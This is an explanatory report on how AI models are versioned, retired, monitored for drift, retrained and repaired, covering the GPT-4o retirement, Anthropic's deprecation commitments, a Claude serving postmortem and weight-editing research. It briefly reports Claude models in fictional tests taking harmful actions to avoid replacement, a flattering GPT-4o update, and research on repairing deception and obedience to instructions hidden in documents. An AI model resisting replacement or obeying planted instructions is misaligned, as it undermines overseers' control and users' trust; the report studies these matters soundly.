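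The nine developers earned an average of 44% of the available points. All of them offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to a fixed snapshot. Many customers instead use an alias, a general name that the supplier assigns to whichever version it currently recommends. Only two developers published a list of which version each alias stood for. DeepSeek kept one alias in service for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

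Eight of the nine put out release notes, mostly about new models and prices. Three or four described changes in how existing versions behaved (the paper gives both numbers). None offered a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request a version with a date in its name, and the report doesn't link that version to either model.

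The audit measured disclosure, not whether anyone secretly changed a pinned model. One person assigned the scores, and a second checked the evidence for them. But the audit shows that better disclosure is practical. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each version by a fingerprint computed from its contents, much as signed phone updates are identified. A customer who records the fingerprint can later check whether the contents have changed. Customers without a fingerprint must trust the supplier or keep asking the same test questions and look for changes in the answers. Such testing may be risky, because six of the nine developers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language that might cover it.

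Other hosts can also keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, so a customer could have gained nearly five months by changing hosts. Abraham and Bucknall warn, however, that a model with the same name may behave differently on another host, which may add its own filters or store the weights less precisely to save memory.

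### The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

Most chatbot users can't pin a model version. OpenAI made GPT-4o the standard model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. After users protested, OpenAI brought it back. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

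*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined, and classified 22,879 as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
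|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Only 2% of the posts that the model could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu concludes that a supplier's new version may not be an adequate replacement for users, even if it is technically superior. The sample can't show how common this feeling was, since people content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and each account posted about ten times on average. It does show that users who value how a model converses lose something when it goes, even if every answer from the new one is more accurate, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure that loss.

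The dispute also exposed a gap in pinning. Programmers could call the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew through an alias, which OpenAI withdrew on 17 February 2026. The company had planned to offer the model's later improvements as a dated version, but had not done so when Wu wrote. The newest fixed version, from November 2024, is one of the models leaving the API in January 2027.

OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting users to move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It had already withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for flattering users, and it described GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o because they were attached to it, and OpenAI regarded that attachment, at least in some cases, as a fault. Disagreements over what counts as a fault rarely arise under right-to-repair laws, since everyone agrees that a cracked phone screen,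 for example, is broken.

### Kept weights and the suppliers' reply

Anthropic has partly committed to keeping old versions. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models that it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement, record any preferences the model expresses, and keep the transcript with a report on the model's use, but it didn't promise to act on those preferences. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

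Anthropic gives several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and the company hopes that a gentler retirement will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences that matter morally.

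Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its old models is less useful to customers than a spare part they hold themselves. Anthropic can bring an old model back, as Airbus brought back L103+, but its customers can't. The company says only that it hopes to reopen access some day. The promise also ends if Anthropic closes, when customers would most need the weights.

Suppliers reply first that old versions take up computing capacity. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Google gave capacity as its reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026. The forum post *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email in which OpenAI gives reliability and a simpler choice of models as reasons for its 2026 shutdowns.

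A little-used model is expensive to run because its machines are mostly idle. In an invented example, a supplier runs its popular model on 1,000 machines that are busy 70% of the time. An old model with one ten-thousandth of the traffic needs only 7% of one machine, but the supplier must keep two loaded with its weights in case one fails. Those two are busy 3.5% of the time, so each answer costs 20 times as much as one from the popular model. This is a good reason to charge more for old models, as OpenAI presumably does when it offers dedicated machines, but a weaker reason to withdraw them from customers who would pay.

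Suppliers also reply that keeping an old version in use keeps its known faults in use. A phone maker can send security patches to an old phone, but a pinned AI model gets none, because patching its weights would make it a different version. If somebody publishes a phrase that makes the model grant refunds it shouldn't, every customer still using that version remains exposed. Microsoft therefore reserves the right to retire a model early if it has security or compliance problems. A supplier could often take a less drastic step, such as adding a filter for the phrase without changing the weights, as long as it told customers what it had changed and when.

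How far the second reply justifies overruling an owner depends on who gets hurt. A retailer that knowingly keeps a model with the refund fault risks mostly its own money, so it has a strong claim to decide for itself. A hospital that keeps a faulty risk score has a much weaker claim, because it endangers patients who had no say. GPT-4o's users were choosing for themselves, but OpenAI believed the model was harming some of them.

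## How far a model declines if it is left alone

When a customer pins a model or an authority locks one, the model stays the same while the world changes. The harm depends on how fast the model gets worse. Re-approving every change is practical if models stay accurate for years, because changes are then rare. But if models decline within months, people using a fixed one face more and more mistakes.

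An invented example puts numbers on this. A model makes 10,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs $5, and the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points with every month since training. Each month of age therefore adds 20 mistakes, or $100, to the monthly cost. If the owner pays C dollars each time to retrain and test the model, the cheapest interval is

months between retrainings = √(2C / 100).

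When C is $5,000, the owner should retrain every ten months, and retraining and extra mistakes will cost about $950 a month in total. If outside approval raises C to $50,000, the best interval grows to about 32 months and the monthly cost to about $3,100. Strict approval is expensive mainly for models that decline quickly. If this model declined a tenth as fast, the owner could retrain about every eight years with the same approval, at a total cost of about $1,000 a month.

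### What changes when a model drifts

Sometimes only the inputs change. If a shop that uses a model to score refund claims for fraud starts selling shoes, the model will receive many claims of a kind that was rare in its training data, even though the signs of fraud haven't changed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) calls this covariate shift. Software can often detect it without fresh labels (the right answers for new cases) by comparing new inputs with old ones.

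The frequency of outcomes can also change. During an epidemic, the share of coughing patients who have flu might rise from one in ten to one in three, while flu causes the same symptoms as before. A model that learned the old share will underestimate everyone's risk. Detecting this change requires some information about outcomes, but a laboratory's weekly total may be enough.

The hardest change to detect is concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. Since 2007, Hong Kong's public hospitals have used APACHE IV, a formula that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death. It overestimated deaths there between 2008 and 2018. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the error to advances in care, which made a patient with the same readings more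 likely to survive. The formula came from American hospitals, so part of the error may be due to differences between the two places rather than change over time. Either way, finding the error required comparing the estimates with what happened to the patients, because the readings alone would not have revealed it.

### A drift alarm and its limits

Lenders commonly measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into bins, works out each bin's share of the old and new cases, and adds up

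(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the bins. Suppose half the shop's refund claims used to be for clothes and half for electronics, and now 70% are for clothes. Clothes contribute 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, and electronics contribute −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102. The index is about 0.17. A growing bin can't cancel out a shrinking one, because both add a positive amount.

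*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and 100 claims in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 claims in each, it averages about 0.002. The review cites statisticians who would replace the fixed limits with a significance test. It also notes that the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample, so the shop's first claim for shoes would set off the alarm.

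Even a real change in the inputs doesn't prove the model has become less accurate. If the shop's model gets 95% of clothes claims and 90% of electronics claims right, the move to 70% clothes raises its overall accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5%. A move to 70% electronics would have lowered it to 91.5%, and the index would still have been 0.17.

A model can also be unreliable when monitoring raises no alarm. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. Neither its six inputs nor the frequency of severe thirst had changed significantly, but its risk estimates were clearly too extreme. A sample this small could miss a modest change in the inputs, and the estimates may have been too extreme from the start.

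### Evidence of decline

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure decline across many models. They paired four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided the later error by the error at training time. They found decline in 91% of the 128 pairs, although they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

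The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse and doesn't measure how much worse they got. Some models stayed almost as accurate for several years. On one dataset, a simple linear model remained accurate, while a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail. The study's design may also make decline look more common than it is. Eleven of the datasets were share prices, which can rise beyond anything in the training year, and two of the four model types were built from decision trees, which can't follow a trend beyond the range they were trained on.

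*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The table shows two measures of their performance. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The calibration slope compares estimated risks with actual ones. It should be 1, and a lower slope means the model's high estimates are too high and its low ones too low.

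| What the system predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC from month six | Slope before use | Slope from month six | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

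Calibration usually failed first. In the first six months, the ward and sepsis systems each lost only 0.01 of AUROC, but their calibration slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients would have noticed the problem late, and until then its staff would have been responding to thresholds that no longer corresponded to the same level of risk.

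Changes in the patients explained little of this. In the ward system, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding figure for changes in patients' demographics was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, unfinished laboratory tests and notes that staff hadn't finished. These are associations from a single organisation, so they don't prove the cause. But if missing inputs caused the decline, getting data into the system sooner might help the hospital more than retraining the model. The hospital can also count missing inputs immediately, weeks before it has all the outcomes.

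Zhao and colleagues found much less decline. They trained a separate model on each year of intensive-care admissions in Hong Kong from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The 2013 model had the highest, at 0.881. Using data that was nine years older therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.026, a smaller drop than three of Kopanitsa's four systems had within two years.

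The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues left out nearly a quarter of the admissions because their records were incomplete, and incomplete records were the problem that mattered most in Kopanitsa's hospitals. They also tracked only AUROC from year to year, which can miss errors in the predicted number of deaths. The old APACHE IV formula, for example, ranked Hong Kong's patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but overestimated how many would die.

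How developers test a model before release also affects how durable it appears. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for detecting drift, warns that randomly mixing old and recent records can make a model look more robust than it is. The Hong Kong study's main AUROC of 0.907 came from such a mixture. The model trained on 2017 records and tested on 2018 records scored lower, but it also had far less training data.

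Training methods can slow the decline. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model of clinical records trained only on the latest year lost 11.5% of its performance in two years at one site, while a method designed to withstand drift lost 2.64% in one of the tests. A model that declines slowly can still be a poor choice. Another method lost only 1.77% over eight years, but its worst-case performance was the poorest to begin with.

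Outside medicine, some models hardly need retraining. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared ten kinds of model on more than 43,000 series of retail sales, on schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Models retrained less often stayed accurate and used less computing. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that retraining periodically instead of continuously can reduce computing by up to 75%, and that for some products never retraining was best. This is probably because the models receive the latest sales figures every time they make a forecast, while their weights hold only general patterns that change slowly, such as the effect of a holiday.

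Online conversation seems to change faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict which questions would attract interest on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The classifier grew steadily less accurate over 52 weeks, and retraining it every 13 weeks recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Because these results differ so much, a supplier can't assume its model will decline at the same rate as someone else's. It can estimate the rate by training on old data and testing on each later period, as Vela and colleagues recommend. It also has to check the live inputs, which may be messier than the historical records.

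### When to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. This lets the owner book staff and testing in advance, and it suits a regulator who wants to know when versions will change. But some of the retraining will be unnecessary, and if something changes the day after a retraining, users have to wait for the next one. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on secure AI systems, says many organisations therefore rebuild the model from scratch every month or year and make smaller updates in between if something urgent comes up. The smaller updates are cheaper but can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

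Retraining whenever a drift alarm sounds seems more efficient, but the alarm takes no account of cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, calculate the total cost of a policy as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period),

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They tested several policies on Australian electricity prices, and compared them with the best schedule anyone could have chosen in hindsight.

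| Policy | Retrainings when α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings when α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Drift alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecasting the gain from retraining | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

The figures are averages over repeated trials. The alarm led to the same decisions at both retraining costs, so it retrained too often when the cost was high and too seldom when it was low. The third policy, which the researchers designed, predicts how accurate the old and retrained models will be and retrains only if the gain seems worth the cost. It had the lowest total cost of any practical policy on six of their seven datasets. Its weakness is that somebody must estimate α, although the researchers found that moderate errors in the estimate did little harm.

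According to *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), models for advertising auctions, recommendations and trading sometimes update almost continuously, learning from every new batch of data, so operators must decide how much the model should learn from each observation. This works best when outcomes arrive quickly and single mistakes do little harm, as with clicks on advertisements. The main risk is that a faulty batch, or one planted by an attacker, changes the model before anyone has checked the data.

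Continuous learning would be particularly difficult for the sepsis system in Kopanitsa's study because doctors may take two weeks to confirm a case. A model that learned from yesterday's records would count unconfirmed cases as healthy patients. Its engineers would have to wait for the diagnoses before using the data, and would lose much of the speed they wanted.

For a high-stakes system, a drift alarm is more useful as a reason to investigate than as an automatic trigger for retraining. Staff can first check for missing inputs, then collect the correct answers for a sample of recent cases before deciding whether to retrain.

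### When a model changes its own training data

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes it will later learn from. Suppose a sepsis model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk, and the hospital sends an alert for anyone at 20% or more. Without treatment, 300 of these patients would develop sepsis. Because of the alerts, nurses treat the patients early and prevent half the cases, so the records contain only 150 cases.

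The model now appears to overestimate risk, since only 15% of the patients it flagged fell ill. If engineers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 15%. The alerts will stop, and 300 of the next 1,000 such patients will develop sepsis. Retraining it again on those cases would bring the alerts back. Measured accuracy can fall because a system is useful, and retraining can then remove the benefit.

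A model's influence on decisions can also make it look more accurate than it is. Kopanitsa's ward system predicts whether a patient will move to intensive care within 24 hours, and doctors may move a patient because of a high score, which would make the prediction correct.

Kopanitsa looked for signs of feedback in the records of how staff responded to alerts. The association with worsening calibration was weak in both systems that had such records (−0.07 for the ward system and −0.06 for the sepsis system), and both intervals included zero. The corresponding figures for missing inputs were −0.42 and −0.38. Feedback therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the decline, but accepting or dismissing an alert is only a rough sign of what treatment followed. The study also excluded retrained systems, so it provides no evidence about how much damage retraining on affected data would do.

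Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording each alert and treatment, so that engineers can try to separate a patient's original risk from the effect of care. A more reliable method is to ignore the model's advice for a small random group of cases and record the outcomes. A shop could do this by paying a random 1% of the refund claims its model would have refused, then investigating whether they were honest. A hospital would struggle to justify this method for sepsis, because it would have to withhold alerts that it believes save lives.

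### Language models and their knowledge dates

A language model's training text ends at a certain date, so its weights contain nothing about later events. If a law has changed since then, the model may state the old version as if it were current. The model keeps the abilities it had at release, but its users need up-to-date information that it doesn't have.

*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) measured this decline on news articles by comparing a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later articles, the model that was not updated had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A 30% rise is like having to choose among 13 equally likely words instead of ten. The models had at most 770 million weights, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants. News also changes faster than most subjects,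 and a rise in perplexity can't be converted directly into a number of wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues also tried to prepare models for the future without future data. They averaged the weights of past versions, and they extended the recent trend in the weights. No method consistently did better than the latest ordinary version, on news or on tasks such as classifying satellite images. In some cases, moving the weights against the recent trend worked best. Developers therefore have no reliable way to prepare a model in advance for next year's changes.

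They can supply new facts through retrieved documents, which change the model's context but not its weights, as Afdideh and colleagues explain. The retailer's policy page already works this way, as long as the model follows the page when it conflicts with the model's training.

Documents are a poorer substitute for further training when the change affects how the model handles nearly every conversation. If customers start writing in a dialect that was rare in the training text, a glossary will help with some words but won't make the model fluent. New kinds of reasoning, or resistance to new forms of attack, may also need more training. If an instruction in the prompt isn't enough, the retailer will have to ask the supplier for a newer model.

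Stored information can also go wrong. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many sessions and keep notes between them. Their reliability fell even though their weights never changed. The paper traces the decline to compressing old notes, confusing similar ones, revising facts that have changed, and routine maintenance of the memory. Information derived from other notes suffered most, and the agents' replies could still look normal. For example, if the retailer's assistant kept a running total of a customer's refunds and one refund was later cancelled, the total might still include it. Retraining the model would not correct the total, so staff would have to find it in the assistant's memory and recalculate it.

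## Whether a fault in a trained model can be repaired without damaging the rest

A fault outside the weights, such as a wrong total in an agent's memory, can look much like a fault in the model, so a repair has to start with finding the faulty part of the system.

### Three faults that were not in the weights

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

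| Fault | What users saw | Cause | Began | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | Poorer answers, often for a whole conversation | A routing error sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | 2 September |
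| Lost words | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | New code for choosing words exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for the same chips | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The error affected some users much more than others, because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same wrong server.

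An earlier repair to the serving code caused the lost words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment, and the serving code picks one of the likelier candidates. Some steps in this code used more numerical precision than others, so they could rank different candidates as likeliest, and the code sometimes dropped the likeliest one. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest candidates occasionally returned completely wrong ones. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

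Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

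Retraining Claude would have taken far longer and fixed none of this. Running the same weights, prompt and settings somewhere else is a quicker way to narrow down such a fault. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds never got the stray characters, and the code that isolated the word-choosing bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. If the wrong answers appear on every machine, even without the retailer's prompt and documents, the weights are the likely cause.

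### From a new prompt to a new model

A maintainer who finds a fault in the model's behaviour can choose among seven kinds of repair. The table lists them from the outermost to the deepest and gives a rough time for each, excluding testing.

| Repair | What it changes | Time | Main cost | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions before each conversation | Minutes | Slightly more computing per conversation | The instruction also affects cases that nobody had in mind |
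| Filter | Nothing in the model; separate software blocks some questions or answers | Minutes to days | Running and reviewing the filter | It blocks harmless messages |
| Adapter | A small set of added numbers; the original weights stay as they are | Hours to days | Good examples, some computing | It shifts other answers while it is switched on |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Hours to weeks | More computing, wider tests | The model forgets things the new examples don't cover |
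| Weight edit | A few chosen tables of weights | Seconds to minutes per fact | Access to the weights, specialist skill | Related facts change too, and damage builds up |
| Unlearning | Weights that help the model reproduce certain material | Hours to days | Tests for hidden traces | Harmless questions on the subject get worse answers |
| Retraining from the start | Every weight | Months | Computing, data, a full set of new tests | Behaviour may change anywhere |

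Suppose the retailer stops its assistant from promising 60-day refunds by adding "Refunds are available for 30 days only" to the prompt. A customer whose kettle breaks after two months may have longer to claim under consumer law, but the assistant may now turn her away. If somebody notices the problem, the retailer can correct the sentence in a minute.

A filter's side effects depend on how rare the fault is. If 20 of the assistant's 20,000 daily conversations contain a false promise, a filter that catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 18 false promises and about 200 harmless conversations. Narrowing the filter to answers that mention both "refund" and "60" would block fewer harmless conversations, but it would miss a promise of "two months".

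Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples, and nothing in that calculation protects skills the examples don't use. Specialists call the loss of those skills catastrophic forgetting. The usual defence is rehearsal, which means mixing older examples with the new ones. An adapter can also change unrelated answers, because its weights affect the calculation for every question. The retailer could switch it on only for questions about refunds, but would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

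A model can learn new facts while forgetting little of what it learned before. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts by training them on stories that put the facts in context. Over five batches, the models' knowledge of the earlier facts declined modestly, and their scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, didn't fall.

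The amount of computing a repair takes is a poor measure of how much it changes the model. According to Afdideh and colleagues, European Commission guidelines for general-purpose models classify modifications using a threshold of one-third of the computing used in the original training. They cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that editing a model's weights can alter its behaviour substantially with almost no computing.

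### Changing one fact in the weights

A weight edit is the closest thing a trained model has to the programmer's change from 60 to 30. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal signals for the words "Space Needle", which made it less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one signal at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

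From this they inferred that certain middle layers work like a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, goes in, and a list that represents what the model knows about the subject, called the value, comes out. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the table of weights W that turns keys into values. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor first averages the keys that the name produces after various opening words, which gives k\*. A search then finds a value v\* that leads the model to answer "Paris" while keeping its other ideas about the Space Needle much the same. The new table is

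Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the one the table gives now. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. The formula makes the output for k\* exactly v\* while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. The method is called rank-one because it adds the product of one column and one row to the table.

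A two-by-two table can show both the success and the damage. Let W and C each be the identity, which returns any key unchanged. Suppose the edit should change the output for the key (1, 0) to (1, 1). The gap is then (0, 1), the divisor is 1, and the edited table has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), which has nothing in common with it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
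| (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) |

The last key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output makes an unintended move of 0.6 of the correction. In a real model the keys have thousands of entries, and the keys for many subjects overlap a little.

C can reduce this damage but may also move it elsewhere. If the sample of ordinary text had produced the key (0.6, 0.8) ten times and (0.8, −0.6) once, the output for the common key would move only to about (0.6, 0.89). But the output for (0, 1), which the first edit left unchanged, would fall to about (0, 0.36). The sample therefore has to resemble what users ask.

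The method works well on single facts. Meng and colleagues tried it on 10,000 facts, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on one fact scored 99.6%, but its score fell to 47.2% when the question was reworded, so the model had mostly learned a particular sentence.

### What thousands of edits do

Maintainers rarely have just one fact to correct. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, 100 facts at a time, and tested its general language skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With two editing methods, those skills fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits, and with a sturdier method they collapsed after 8,000.

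Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to a few dominant patterns in the weights. When they rebuilt the edited tables from only the strongest 5% of these patterns, the model kept about 63% of its performance. Random changes to the strongest patterns did far more harm than equally large changes to weak ones, and repeated edits gradually distorted the strong ones. They therefore removed from each edit any part that would have altered the strong patterns. With this change, the models kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits.

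The protected models still lost some neighbouring facts. On one set of questions, the unedited Llama 3 favoured the right answer about a neighbouring fact 90% of the time, but after 10,000 edits the protected versions did so only 55% to 66% of the time. A test of general skills alone would not have revealed this. On a second set of questions, most protected versions showed no such loss.

Making many edits to a model one at a time is harder than making them all at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that two well-known methods failed within about 2,000 single edits, although applying 10,000 edits at once still worked. They developed a way to edit one at a time so that the weights after each edit match those a single combined edit of the original model would have produced. In theory, this keeps the total change within a fixed limit however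 many edits follow, while under the older methods the limit grows with every edit. The guarantee covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers whose edits don't depend on each other. It also requires keeping the original weights, which a careful maintainer would do anyway for rollback.

Their results for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, show what the new method preserves and what it doesn't.

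| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited question | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer to a reworded question | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Same answer as before to an unrelated question | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model stayed competent and gave most of the new answers, but it failed about half the reworded questions. Taken literally, the score for unrelated questions implies that about nine in ten answers changed, though strict marking may account for part of this. On another set of questions, the same measure was 37% after 10,000 edits.

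Other methods degrade after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether models could use edited facts while following instructions. Its method scored 67% on a Llama model after 20 edits and 59% after 40. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its editor for models that handle both pictures and text fell to near zero on most measures after ten edits in a row, while a rival method designed for long sequences of edits remained stable through 100.

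A fact that changes often, such as a price or a refund period, is better kept in a retrieved document than in the model's weights. Editing the weights makes more sense for a few stable corrections in a model that has to work without documents.

### An industrial patch with an acceptance test

*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a company using further training to repair a model it already had in use. "Brownfield" is a builder's term for land that has already been built on. The model, TuringThinker-7B, has about seven billion weights and was weak at competitive programming problems.

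To separate lasting faults from chance failures, the engineers first ran the model three times on 65 programming tasks, with three attempts per task in each run, and counted a task as a real failure only if all nine attempts failed. Another model labelled the skills these tasks required, and the engineers generated new practice problems for those skills. A stronger model then wrote the solutions.

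About 650,000 of the model's training examples concerned code, and the patch could replace at most 2% of them. The version the company shipped contained 9,697 examples, or 1.5%. To pass the acceptance test, the patch had to improve scores on two sets of programming problems without lowering scores on two sets of mathematics problems by more than one percentage point.

In the published comparison, a smaller patch of 3,412 examples replaced the same number of old ones in a training set of 269,198. A control model had the same further training without the patch.

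| Test | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces (programming), solved at first attempt | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming), solved at first attempt | 42.6% | 48.8% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 93.3% | 93.0% |

The LiveCodeBench result is the most convincing, because the engineers had not used its tasks to look for failures. They ran each programming test 16 times, and the gains on both were statistically significant. The rise on AIME may mean little, since that test is short and a few extra correct answers would produce it.

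The patch made up a small share of the data, but to install it safely, the engineers trained the model again on more than a quarter of a million familiar examples. The acceptance test measured only programming and mathematics, so it would not have detected a loss of politeness or a new willingness to help with fraud. Rajbahadur and colleagues left the larger shipped patch out of the controlled comparison, so its exact effect on these tests remains unpublished.

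### Automated repair of ten failures

AI agents have begun to design such repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering agreement with a user's mistakes, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and leaking personal information. Chen and Kirchner list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Wen lists the University of California, Berkeley.

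Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw the score before trying again. The score combined three to five tests of the same failure and fell to zero if the model did not improve on all of them, so an agent could not succeed by improving one result at the expense of another. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

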